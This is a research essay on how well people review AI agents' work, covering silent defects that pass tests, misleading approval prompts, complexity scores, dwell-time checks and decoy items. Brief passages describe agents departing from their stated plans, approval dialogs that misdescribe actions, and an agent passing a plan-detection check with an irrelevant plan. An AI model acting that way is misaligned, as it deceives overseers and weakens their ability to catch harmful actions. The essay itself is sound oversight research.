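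Reviewers were more likely to catch a security defect if they spent longer on the review or had often reviewed the same file before, but general reviewing experience didn't help. They were also more likely to catch one in a file with many branching paths, a common measure of complexity, perhaps because they slow down for code that looks difficult. A change spread over many directories can look simple in each one, and the reviewer sees the problem only if she remembers one part while reading another.

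Research on memory fits this explanation. According to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, affects how well reviewers detect defects spread over several places. A developer might therefore find a complicated calculation easier to check than two simple settings in different files that are dangerous only together.

### Silent defects in short programs

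Participants in Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), *Looks Fine to Me*, had to check only one function at a time, so length can't explain their mistakes. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious failure in two and a silent defect in two. The researchers required participants to run a set of tests before handing in their work, and warned them in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

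When the tests failed, a comment pointed to the problem, and participants readily noticed it. But they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%) when the tests passed. Six people fixed both of theirs, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed none. After 34 of the 43 misses, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily reveal this, nor did a test with a cancelled charge. But if a participant entered a charge and a refund of the same amount, the code gave a nonzero balance instead of zero.

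The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The biggest drop came between the first two rows, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to check. Almost everyone did some extra checking, so those who found defects differed from the rest mainly in checking something the task specifically required.

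Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results for the first three tasks. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Practice may explain some of the gain, and one participant said the earlier results had made them suspect a trap.

Those who found the defect also spent longer on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of that difference presumably came from fixing the defect. Those who found it spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for the others, so a careful reader could look idle in a keystroke log.

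Participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked, but their eye movements didn't reliably indicate whether they fixed the defect. Across all participants, people's eyes paused on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other paused on more points during the successful task. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish success from failure either.

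Programming knowledge seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

A visible failure may have made participants briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people.

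The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. People fixed 75% of those in the billing task and 8% in another. Some participants also said the tasks felt unimportant. The high confidence after a miss is harder to dismiss, because a reviewer who feels sure of an item has no reason to ask for help.

### Shortcuts that replace reading

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they check an agent's work. Passi is also one of the three researchers who argued for rebuilding review around the reviewer. The developers described four shortcuts, two of which closely match the mistakes in the programming experiment.

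In the programming experiment, every silent defect passed its tests. Several developers nonetheless treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. One reasonably argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee complete tests, but the experiment's tests were not complete. Tests are more likely to miss a defect when the agent also writes them, because it may misunderstand a requirement the same way in both the code and the tests.

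Developers also took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. They often spent a long time on the plan, and checking it is much quicker than checking the code. But an agent can depart from its plan. One developer said he looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between. A reviewer who does this could miss a file that the agent deleted along the way.

The other two shortcuts were skimming for anything odd and trusting the agent on subjects the developer didn't know. Skimming can reveal that an important file is missing, but it often misses an off-by-one error in a condition. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects means the reviewer checks least where she is most likely to miss an error.

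Some developers varied how closely they reviewed code. One read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Shortcuts are sensible if a failure would do little damage and be easy to see. The developers had good reason to save effort, since they had to review the code again after every correction.

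The interviews can't show how common each shortcut is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble. This seems likely, but they didn't test it.

### Commands without their effects

An item can also be too short to review. For example, the tests of Caper included one-line build commands whose effects depended on a separate file.

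In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of AI agents damaging, losing or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 31 reports, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some prompts showed long chains of commands that were hard to interpret. Others showed an ordinary-looking instruction to run a setup program, and approving it allowed any code in that program to run.

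Another 80 reports involved users who had let the agent act without asking. The two groups overlap a little and together make up 105 of the 290 reports. Zhong and colleagues think the second problem results partly from the first, because people who get hundreds of prompts they can't interpret eventually stop wanting to see them.

The reports came from bug trackers, forums, social media and similar public sources, so they can't show how often prompts fail. People rarely post about a prompt that worked, and some never learn that an agent has leaked a password.

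In 2025, security researchers at Checkmarx showed that the text of an approval request can misdescribe the action it authorises, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*.

### Languages the reviewer reads poorly

The experiments on answer length and silent defects did not compare languages. Friedman and colleagues tested only English speakers and recommend repeating their study in other languages, partly because the same number of words can carry more information in one language than in another. Their results therefore don't show how many more errors the purchasing manager will miss in Polish than in English, or whether a machine translation would help.

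The loss could be large because slower reading and weaker recognition multiply, so two moderate handicaps can together cause a severe one. In the earlier example, a reviewer who reads 30% of a document and recognises 80% of the faults there catches 24% of them. If she read Polish at half her English speed and recognised only 60% of the faults she read, she would get through 15% of the pages in the same time and catch 9% of the faults. The Polish reading speed and recognition rate are invented.

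More time would solve only the first problem. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and they "looked legit". His code may well have been fine, but his review is weak evidence of that. Similarly, a purchasing manager who isn't fluent in Polish may look up an unusual word for "liable" in a contract, find a plausible meaning and move on, while a fluent reader can see at once that the word is unusual.

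A company could measure the effect on its own documents by giving fluent and less fluent readers the same pages with known errors. Until somebody does, it seems safest to assume that a person who reads a language poorly can't approve a serious document in that language on their own.

### Making one item easier to review

The most direct defence against an uninformative prompt is to show what the action does. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which sits between an agent and the computer's files. It holds back every change the agent makes until the user accepts it, and lists the files added, altered, deleted or renamed. The user or the agent can restore the files to an earlier state. By default, the system asks before a command reads files in the user's home directory, because nobody can undo the leak of a password.

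A developer who approves a routine build command would then learn that it had also tried to read her private login key. Caper has a language model judge a command's effects, whereas YoloFS shows the effects to the agent and leaves the final decision to the user.

Zhong and colleagues tried YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, so only the user could still stop them when reviewing the final list of changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, 99% of the time, with fewer interruptions for the user. After a long session, though, the final list may be long, and the user would again have to review a large item.

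Reviewers need a different kind of display to catch silent defects, because the list of changed files may be accurate even when the code has one. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing what the passing tests cover and which requirements are untested. In the billing task, a note that no test included a refund would have pointed participants to the right check. The researchers haven't tested this display, but it addresses the step where most of their participants failed.

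Checklists, such as a list of the clauses that every supplier contract needs, could do something similar for documents. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that checklists help with complex reviews but may make people worse at simple ones, so a company shouldn't attach a checklist to every permission prompt.

Splitting a large submission works best if each part makes sense on its own. A 3,000-line pull request that fixes a bug, renames some files and updates a library should become three pull requests. Cutting it every 200 lines would leave reviewers with fragments and could separate two settings that are dangerous only together. Some of the interviewed developers divided the work before the agent started so they could test each piece separately.

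The evidence for splitting changes is weaker than its popularity suggests. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) compared participants who reviewed a change that mixed several concerns with participants who reviewed the same work as two separate pull requests, and found no measurable difference in review time. At a busy review gate, splitting still adds another approval to the queue.

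If a change has to stay large, the order of its files can be improved. Rahman and colleagues recommend grouping related files, putting the riskiest ones first, and showing how much attention each file has received. A reviewer would then know, before approving the change, that she hadn't opened the last 20 files.

Normalised display shows text in one plain, standard form. It makes invisible characters visible, marks lookalike characters and stops formatting from hiding or rearranging anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Checkmarx recommends related measures, including clearer approval dialogs, cleaning up formatting and limiting the length of the text. These measures ensure that the reviewer sees what is there, but a description can still be false. The approval screen should therefore take its description of the action directly from the command that will run, and keep the agent's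 explanation visibly separate.

For foreign-language material, the equivalent is a translation from a source that had no part in writing the report. A fluent colleague is best for a clause that matters, but a second translation system is cheaper and can narrow down what the colleague has to read.

Suppose the supplier's contracts contain 500 Polish clauses, and each of two systems mistranslates 2% of them, or about ten. If their errors are unrelated, both systems will mistranslate the same clause only 0.2 times on average. Comparing the two translations would then produce about 20 disagreements, which a Polish speaker could check in an hour or so instead of reading all 500 clauses. Real systems will share more errors, especially on ambiguous legal terms, and differences in style will produce some false alarms.

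The second translation should start from the original contracts, because a clause that the assessment left out would be missing from both translations of the extracts.

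## Whether complexity scores and review times reveal careless approval

No company can split every change, translate every clause and find a specialist for every command, so companies have to identify which items are hard to review and which approvals involved too little reading. A complexity score, which estimates how hard an item is to review, can help find the hard items, and dwell time, the time a reviewer spends on an item before deciding, might help find approvals that involved too little reading.

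### Building a complexity score

Software can count the usual ingredients before anyone opens the item.

| Feature | What software counts | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, or changed lines of code | A short command that deletes a great deal |
| Readability | Length of sentences and words | A false statement in plain English |
| Branching | Points where code can take different paths | A dangerous setting in code without branches |
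| Spread | Files and folders changed | Two conflicting lines in one file |
| Mixed languages | Share of text in each language, and words that mix alphabets | A mistranslation in an all-English summary |
| Distance from the task | Share of changed files that the task gives no reason to change | Harm in a file that the task does involve |

The standard measure of branching is cyclomatic complexity, which rises by one at each point where the code can take another path. Code that loops through a list and keeps the numbers that pass a test has two such points, the loop and the test. Cognitive complexity, which the software company SonarSource introduced in 2017, adds a penalty when one branch sits inside another, so the same code scores three. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) contrasts this with a simple choice between three outcomes, which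 scores three for cyclomatic complexity but only one for cognitive complexity.

Distance from the task is the hardest feature to measure, but people already judge an agent's requests in a similar way. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners care less about permissions in general than about whether an action fits the task they have in mind. A developer who asks an agent to fix a failing test expects changes to the test and the code it covers, but not to an unrelated login system.

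The designer then has to decide how much each feature counts. A simple score for code might be

score = (lines changed ÷ 100) + (files changed ÷ 5) + *w* × (share of files outside the task)

where *w* is a weight. Suppose half of the 60 files in the 3,000-line pull request have nothing to do with the failing test. With *w* = 10, it scores 30 + 12 + 5 = 47. A 150-line change to five files, four of them outside the task, scores only 10.5. With *w* = 100, the scores are 92 and 82.5, so the small change looks almost as hard to review as the large one. Nobody can tell from the formula which weight is right.

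The score should also depend on who is reviewing. The supplier assessment is much easier for a colleague who reads Polish well than for the purchasing manager, although every count in the table is the same for both.

### Do the scores predict missed faults?

A company that knows which past items were hard to review can use that data to set the weights. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, using 33,707 pull requests from coding agents. They measured effort by counting reviews and comments, then trained a model to identify the 20% of pull requests that had needed the most effort. The model used features available at submission, such as lines added, file types and whether the description contained a plan.

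On later pull requests, the model ranked a high-effort one above a lower-effort one about 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In projects outside its training data, the figure was 83%. A team that looked only at the highest-scoring 20% of pull requests would have covered 69% of the high-effort ones.

Much of the predictive power came from the size of the change. Size alone scored 93% on later pull requests but only 65% in unfamiliar projects. A model that read only the descriptions scored 52%, barely better than chance, so a company shouldn't rely on an agent's description of its change to decide how much review the change needs.

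But Dao and colleagues predicted how much reviewers commented, which can differ from how much review an item needed. If reviewers habitually approve a certain kind of change without much scrutiny, it receives few comments and the model learns to score it as easy. A defect that nobody noticed would count as evidence that the item was simple. Dao and colleagues leave detecting subtle logic errors to future work.

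Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, used the same public dataset but included pull requests by people, and got weaker results. Features available at submission explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. They think much of the remaining variation comes from reviewers' availability and each project's habits. The two studies are compatible, because identifying the busiest fifth is easier than predicting an exact number.

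They also tried to predict whether a pull request would be accepted. Their best models scored 0.958 on F1, a common measure of accuracy, but a model that always predicted acceptance scored 0.957, because about 92% of the pull requests were accepted. They recommend using such predictions only as advice. Some changes with clear titles and few altered lines looked safe at submission, but reviewers later rejected them for errors in what the code did.

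Experiments on understanding code come closer to measuring whether people make mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues combined ten of them, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. Cognitive complexity correlated at 0.54 with the time people took to understand the code, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with correct answers was only −0.13, and the individual studies ranged from −0.52 to 0.57.

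People in the experiments may have spent longer on difficult code and so got it right anyway. A reviewer with 30 pull requests waiting may not take that extra time, so complexity could affect accuracy more when reviewers are busy. The experiments did not test this, since none involved an approval queue and most used short pieces of code. For now, the correlations are better evidence that a complex item needs more time than that a reviewer will miss a fault in it.

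To validate a score for review, a company would need items with known faults. It could give reviewers 300 of them, rank the items by score, and count the faults caught in each third. If reviewers catch 70 in the hundred items scored easiest, 55 in the middle hundred and 30 in the hardest, the score predicts what they miss. A catch of about 50 in each third would mean it doesn't, even if it predicts comments well. None of these studies made that comparison for people reviewing AI output.

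The company can't choose how to handle a difficult item from its total complexity score alone, even if the score has been validated, because different features call for different remedies. A long change with several unrelated purposes should go back to be split up. One that spreads across many folders may need a second reviewer who knows how they fit together, while a dense calculation or a Polish contract needs a specialist. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging changes that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting complex changes that come without a plan. They would allow exceptions for necessary large changes, which a strict size limit would penalise.

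### Comparing time spent with time needed

The dwell-time mismatch check divides the time a reviewer spent by the least time the content needs. A result far below one suggests she can't have read everything. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, analysed 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute.

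If a hypothetical reviewer approves a 2,000-word report after 40 seconds, the calculation is

2,000 ÷ 238 × 60 ≈ 504 seconds needed

40 ÷ 504 ≈ 0.08

An average reader needs 504 seconds, but many people need less. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, and someone at the top of that range would have a ratio of 0.10. Brysbaert also cites a review concluding that nobody can exceed 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even at that speed the report would take two minutes, so this reviewer hasn't read it all properly in 40 seconds. She may, however, have read the same report yesterday or compared the one figure that had changed.

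Looking for faults probably takes longer than ordinary reading. Brysbaert describes old reading tests in which students had to find a word that spoiled the sense of each short paragraph. On one test with fairly difficult paragraphs, students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At 130 words a minute, the 2,000-word report would take more than 15 minutes. A reviewer with a ratio of 1.0 may therefore still have read too quickly to find a subtle error.

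People who read English as a second language also read it more slowly, and other languages need different word rates because they use more or fewer words to say the same thing. For the supplier assessment, the company would have to time the purchasing manager on Polish pages that she had shown she understood.

Words per minute is a poor measure of how fast someone reviews code. *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (2019) describes an early eye-tracking study in which programmers' eyes stopped far more often on most parts of the code than other readers' eyes did on simple prose. The programmers also moved back and forth between code and comments. The guideline of 200 lines an hour gives a rough minimum review time, but that minimum is half an hour for 100 lines whether they contain a new calculation or repeat the same file rename a hundred times.

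The check is even weaker for permission prompts. At 238 words a minute, a ten-word command takes about two and a half seconds to read. A developer who clicks "approve" after three seconds has a ratio above one, even if the danger is in a script she never opened.

### When the clock misleads

Review time can rise while reviewers do less. In the GitHub study of habituation, Yu and colleagues found that the median time to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the second, while comments became fewer and shorter. They measured from when the pull request opened, so the figure includes waiting time. They think reviewers had longer queues and spent less time actively inspecting the code.

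A timer that starts when the reviewer opens the page would exclude time in the queue, but it would still count time the reviewer spends at lunch, on the phone or in another window.

Measured review times can also make approval look too fast. In Dao and colleagues' data, 28.3% of the agents' pull requests were merged within a minute of opening. The typical one changed 68 lines, which would take about 20 minutes to review at 200 lines an hour, so the ratio of actual to expected review time would be below 0.05. But almost all these quick merges came from OpenAI's Codex, which had 42.9% of its pull requests merged within a minute, compared with 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. This gap is more likely to reflect how people use the two tools than how carefully they read. Some developers may have read the code in Codex before opening the pull request, so the timer started after they had finished reviewing.

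Skilled reviewers also read less of the code. In *GazePrinter* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment on navigating unfamiliar code, experts looked at fewer lines than groups made up mostly of novices. No expert looked at more than 58 lines in a file, while the maximum among the novices was about 90. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) describes earlier research in which experts looked at each element for less time and skipped more elements. A minimum review time that assumes every line is read would flag an expert who knows which lines matter.

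Researchers who run online surveys, and companies that pay people for small online tasks, also get careless answers. They commonly discard answers that come faster than anyone could read the question. This can remove the most obvious careless clicking, but it misses a respondent who watches television with the survey open. The method also suits surveys better than review gates, because survey questions take roughly similar amounts of time and a researcher can lose some careful answers without much harm. Its success in surveys therefore wouldn't show that a minimum review time catches harmful approvals.

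Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether a reviewer's review time falls while her approval rate stays the same, and whether she takes longer when the agent's work is more complex. One reviewer might spend two minutes on simple changes and 20 on complex ones, while another spends eight minutes on everything. A fixed minimum review time could flag the first reviewer more often, although the second has the more worrying pattern. Comparing each reviewer with her own pattern allows for people who read fast, but it requires both complexity scores and review times. A reviewer who is getting better at her job may still look like one who is losing interest.

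Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures but didn't test them. Nobody appears to have published a cut-off that has been checked against the faults missed by reviewers of AI output. The nearest evidence comes from the silent-defect experiment, where successful participants took longer, but the researchers didn't test whether time could identify a careless approval.

### Gaze, scrolling and requests for evidence

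Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at the screen, but it is less informative about whether she understood what she saw. In the silent-defect experiment, eye movements didn't reliably show who would fix the fault. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting results on how experts' and novices' eyes move, and notes that the same measurement can reflect different mental states. Researchers therefore often combine eye tracking with interviews or performance tests. In one study it cites, changing the background colours in a code editor affected where novices looked but didn't significantly affect how well they understood the code.

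Scrolling and file-opening records are easier to collect, and they are most useful for showing what a reviewer didn't read. If she never opened 40 of the 60 files, she didn't read them in that window. Scrolling through all 60 wouldn't prove that she read them, because she may have only moved the page.

Requests for more evidence seem more promising, because a reviewer has to think of something to check. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Opening the script behind a command or asking for the original contract would count. Practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study wanted clearer records of what an agent had accessed, so a button that shows this could help reviewers and also provide data.

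Counting reviewers' requests would still be misleading, because nearly everyone in the silent-defect experiment made some extra check, including most of those who missed the defect. A company would therefore have to examine what reviewers ask for, which is harder.

How often a reviewer overrides the machine is another possible signal. Ghanem would compare that rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. The comparison works only over enough items. If an agent makes one error in 1,000 items, there is a 90% chance that 100 items contain no errors, and a careful reviewer could correctly approve them all.

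Yu and colleagues recommend a second inspection after a long run of approvals. Whether a run is suspicious depends on the normal approval rate. In the last tenth of their records, reviewers approved 42.4% of pull requests. If decisions were independent, about one in 5,000 sequences of ten decisions at that rate would be all approvals by chance. At the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, more than one in five sequences of 50 would be all approvals.

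Hospitals interpret similar figures with caution. Ancker and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, often with good reason. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with inattention. It recommends tracking several measures together, including response times, reasons for overrides and patient outcomes. For a review gate, the equivalent of patient outcomes would be the faults people find after approval.

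### How many flags would be real

Flags on reviewers' decisions have the same problem with rare harm as automated checks on pull requests. Suppose reviewers make 10,000 decisions, ten of which approve something harmful. A monitoring system flags 80% of the harmful approvals and 5% of the other decisions:

10 × 0.80 = 8 real flags

9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms

The company gets about 508 flags, and only one in 63 marks a harmful approval. If each second look takes ten minutes, checking them all takes about 85 hours, or more than ten hours for each harmful approval. The second reviewer will also see long runs of harmless items, and may become as inattentive as the first.

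Checking the flagged decisions still finds many more harmful approvals than checking at random. A random sample of 508 decisions would contain an average of 0.5 harmful approvals, compared with eight among the flagged ones. Spending 85 hours to find those eight may be worthwhile if each could have destroyed a customer database, but may not be if they were spelling mistakes in internal notes.

Dao and colleagues' results are a real example of the same problem. Among 1,699 small pull requests, their model ranked high-effort ones above others 96% of the time. But so few small pull requests needed much effort that only about 12 of the 340 in the highest-scoring fifth (3.5%) did.

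The 5% false alarm rate could also be too low. A rule that flagged every merge within a minute would have flagged 28.3% of all the pull requests in that study. At that rate, 10,000 decisions would produce more than 2,800 flags.

A second signal can help if it is wrong in different cases from the first. If the company had two independent signals, each as accurate as the one in the example, and acted only when both appeared, it would have about 31 flags, six of them correct, but would miss four harmful approvals instead of two. Short dwell times and unopened files often reflect the same behaviour, so combining them would remove fewer false alarms. Combining a short dwell time with a change far outside the task would probably work better.

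Some flags that turn up no harmful content may still reveal careless approval. For example, a reviewer might have approved 400 flagged reports without reading them, and all 400 might be harmless. Checking those reports again would achieve little. The company would do better to find out why she had so many to approve and whether they all needed her approval.

### Monitoring the people who review

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer might collect review times to find overloaded teams and later use them to decide who gets a bonus. That could be unfair, because reviewers may be fast because they are experts or slow because they are reading in a second language. Participants in Salerno and colleagues' study cited time pressure, fatigue and too much information as reasons for giving up on reviewing an agent's work. If the employer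 sets the deadlines, it is partly responsible for the short review times it would be punishing.

Their other concern is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A reviewer who knows that the report needs 504 seconds can leave it open for nine minutes while she answers her email. She can also write trivial comments if her employer counts comments, or refuse harmless items if it counts refusals.

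Submitters can also manipulate complexity scores by splitting a large change into pieces that each stay below the limit. Dao and colleagues' software detected plans by looking for certain words in the description, so an agent could pass this check with a plan that had little to do with the change. Because an attacker can control most of what a score measures, a low score should never exempt a dangerous action, such as a payment, from its usual approval.

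One reply to both objections is to use the data only for whole teams. Ghanem's indicators include the median review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue. If a team has 10 minutes per item and its items need 30, a manager can see the problem without knowing any one reviewer's times. But the manager can't tell from team figures which approval needs checking, and could miss one careless reviewer among nine careful ones.

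A flag on an individual item could trigger a second look but no penalty. The system would send the item to another reviewer without naming the first, and the employer would keep the record out of performance reviews. Reviewers would then have less reason to cheat, but if a second look delays her work by a day, a reviewer still has a reason to keep an item open longer just to avoid a flag. In a small team, her colleagues may also guess whose approval it was.

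A company can avoid much of the surveillance by showing the information only to the reviewer. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their own approval rates have changed, alongside defects later found in what they approved. The approval screen could also show a reviewer, before she decides, that she has opened 20 of 60 files. She might have a good reason to stop there, and she is best placed to know. A reviewer who no longer cares could ignore the message, so the company would still need a second person to check the most damaging actions.

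## Whether decoy items measure and improve reviewers' attention

A company can't tell from review times or complexity scores which approved items contained a fault. But it can mix decoys in with the real items. Decoys are harmless items with a fault the company has planted, so if a reviewer approves one, the company knows which fault she missed.

### Planting a fault safely

Suppose the purchasing manager's employer wants to know whether she would notice a summary that misstates a contract. The employer has to choose this kind of fault first, because the result will apply to few other kinds. It then takes an old supplier assessment that somebody has checked thoroughly and changes the notice period in the English summary to contradict the contract. The altered copy arrives in her queue like any other assessment.

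The reviewer knows that decoys exist, but not when to expect one. She catches this one if she refuses or questions it because of the notice period. Sending it back over a spelling mistake shouldn't count as a catch. After she decides, the system tells her that it was a decoy and shows her the altered line.

The employer also has to record how often she rejects sound assessments, so that it knows her false alarm rate as well as her catch rate. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommend using cases the reviewer has never seen and having an independent person confirm the right answer.

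A decoy must never take effect, even if the reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, which in effect gave each tester one decoy, only the text on the screen changed. A decoy pull request can sit in a copy of the project that has no connection to the real code. A second barrier is safer, because the software that keeps track of decoys can fail. The planted fault should also do little damage if it escapes, so a wrong setting is better than working malicious code. A manager might forward a decoy assessment to a colleague before she decides, so her employer needs a way to recall every copy.

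Only the organisation that runs the review gate should plant decoys. If an outsider sends faulty code to test whether reviewers notice it, the reviewers can't tell the test from an attack.

### Fictional weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used this method the longest. In threat image projection, software merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. When the screener reports the weapon, the system displays a message that it was fake. Because the weapon isn't actually in the bag, missing it does no harm.

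The system also records each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional weapons she reports. Many airports follow an EU rule that screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The average hit rate at the European airport in that study was 88%, and earlier studies had reported roughly 80% to 90%.

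Screeners may do much worse in other tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests and airports, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't be valid, but the large gap between them is a good reason not to treat a decoy score as the catch rate for real weapons.

Some evidence suggests that the fictional weapons also improve screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted the system than at those that had not. Screeners also said the system made the job more engaging. The airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, such as training, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how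 much of the gain came from the decoys.

### Why people miss rare targets

Decoys might improve attention by making faults less rare. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in visual-search experiments, in which people look for a target in a cluttered picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

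Real targets are often rarer than that. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer are likely to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Harmful commands from a good coding agent could be even rarer.

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a target from its surroundings (lower *sensitivity*) or less willing to say they have found one (a stricter *criterion*). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target, but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. Professionals didn't differ detectably from novices.

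The true shift may be smaller than these studies suggest. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which may be because journals favoured striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The tasks also used pictures, such as letters, bags and medical scans. I expect that reviewers of code and contracts who have seen no harmful item for months also need more convincing before they object, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from these experiments.

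### Better detection or more refusals

If rarity mainly affects willingness, then adding decoys might only make reviewers refuse more of everything. The standard measure of sensitivity, called d′, helps to tell the two apart:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. In an illustration by Gan and Gan, a reviewer catches 50% of faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.645. If she lowers her standard of proof until she flags 20% of sound items, she catches 79% of the faulty ones. Her d′ is the same, so she is no better at telling faulty items from sound ones.

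| 1,000 items, 10 of them harmful | Harmful items caught | Harmless items refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to refuse | 5 | about 50 |
| Readier to refuse | about 8 | about 198 |

She stops three more harmful items but also rejects about 150 more harmless ones. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for changes to a customer database but not for internal notes.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, including a second searcher and forced delays. *Individual differences* reports that only one increased the detection of rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes this remedy. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target. Half of the images in each burst had a target, and people were told after each of these images whether they had been right. The rarity of targets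 in the ordinary images then no longer led people to miss more of them, but people raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. Two later studies, one with professional baggage screeners and one with people who check cell samples for cervical cancer, found that bursts also improved d′.

Chen and Howe also say a simpler remedy has had some success. People found a rare tool more often when another kind of tool appeared frequently. But including a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

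Chen and Howe compared decoys with a second reader. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share with targets from 4% to 44%. With shapes designed to look like tumours, decoys increased both hits and false alarms, and d′ was about the same as with two readers. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. However, the groups were small, with only seven pairs of initial readers, and a company that can't afford a second reviewer might still want a method that works about as well.

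Becker and colleagues found more encouraging results. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 decoys raised the share of Ts they found, with no detectable rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with an eye tracker and two possible targets, decoys raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%, mainly because people were more likely to look at the target.

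This looks like better searching, but the task was so clear-cut that people almost never raised a false alarm, and Becker and colleagues couldn't calculate d′. When an L is obviously not a T, people who become more willing to say "yes" will still rarely raise false alarms. Harmless code often looks suspicious, so decoys might cause more unnecessary refusals in code review.

Becker and colleagues recommend telling people about each decoy, although decoys helped even without this feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item was associated with a larger prevalence effect. This is probably because, when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A company should therefore tell reviewers about decoys, but not give them positive feedback each time they approve something harmless.

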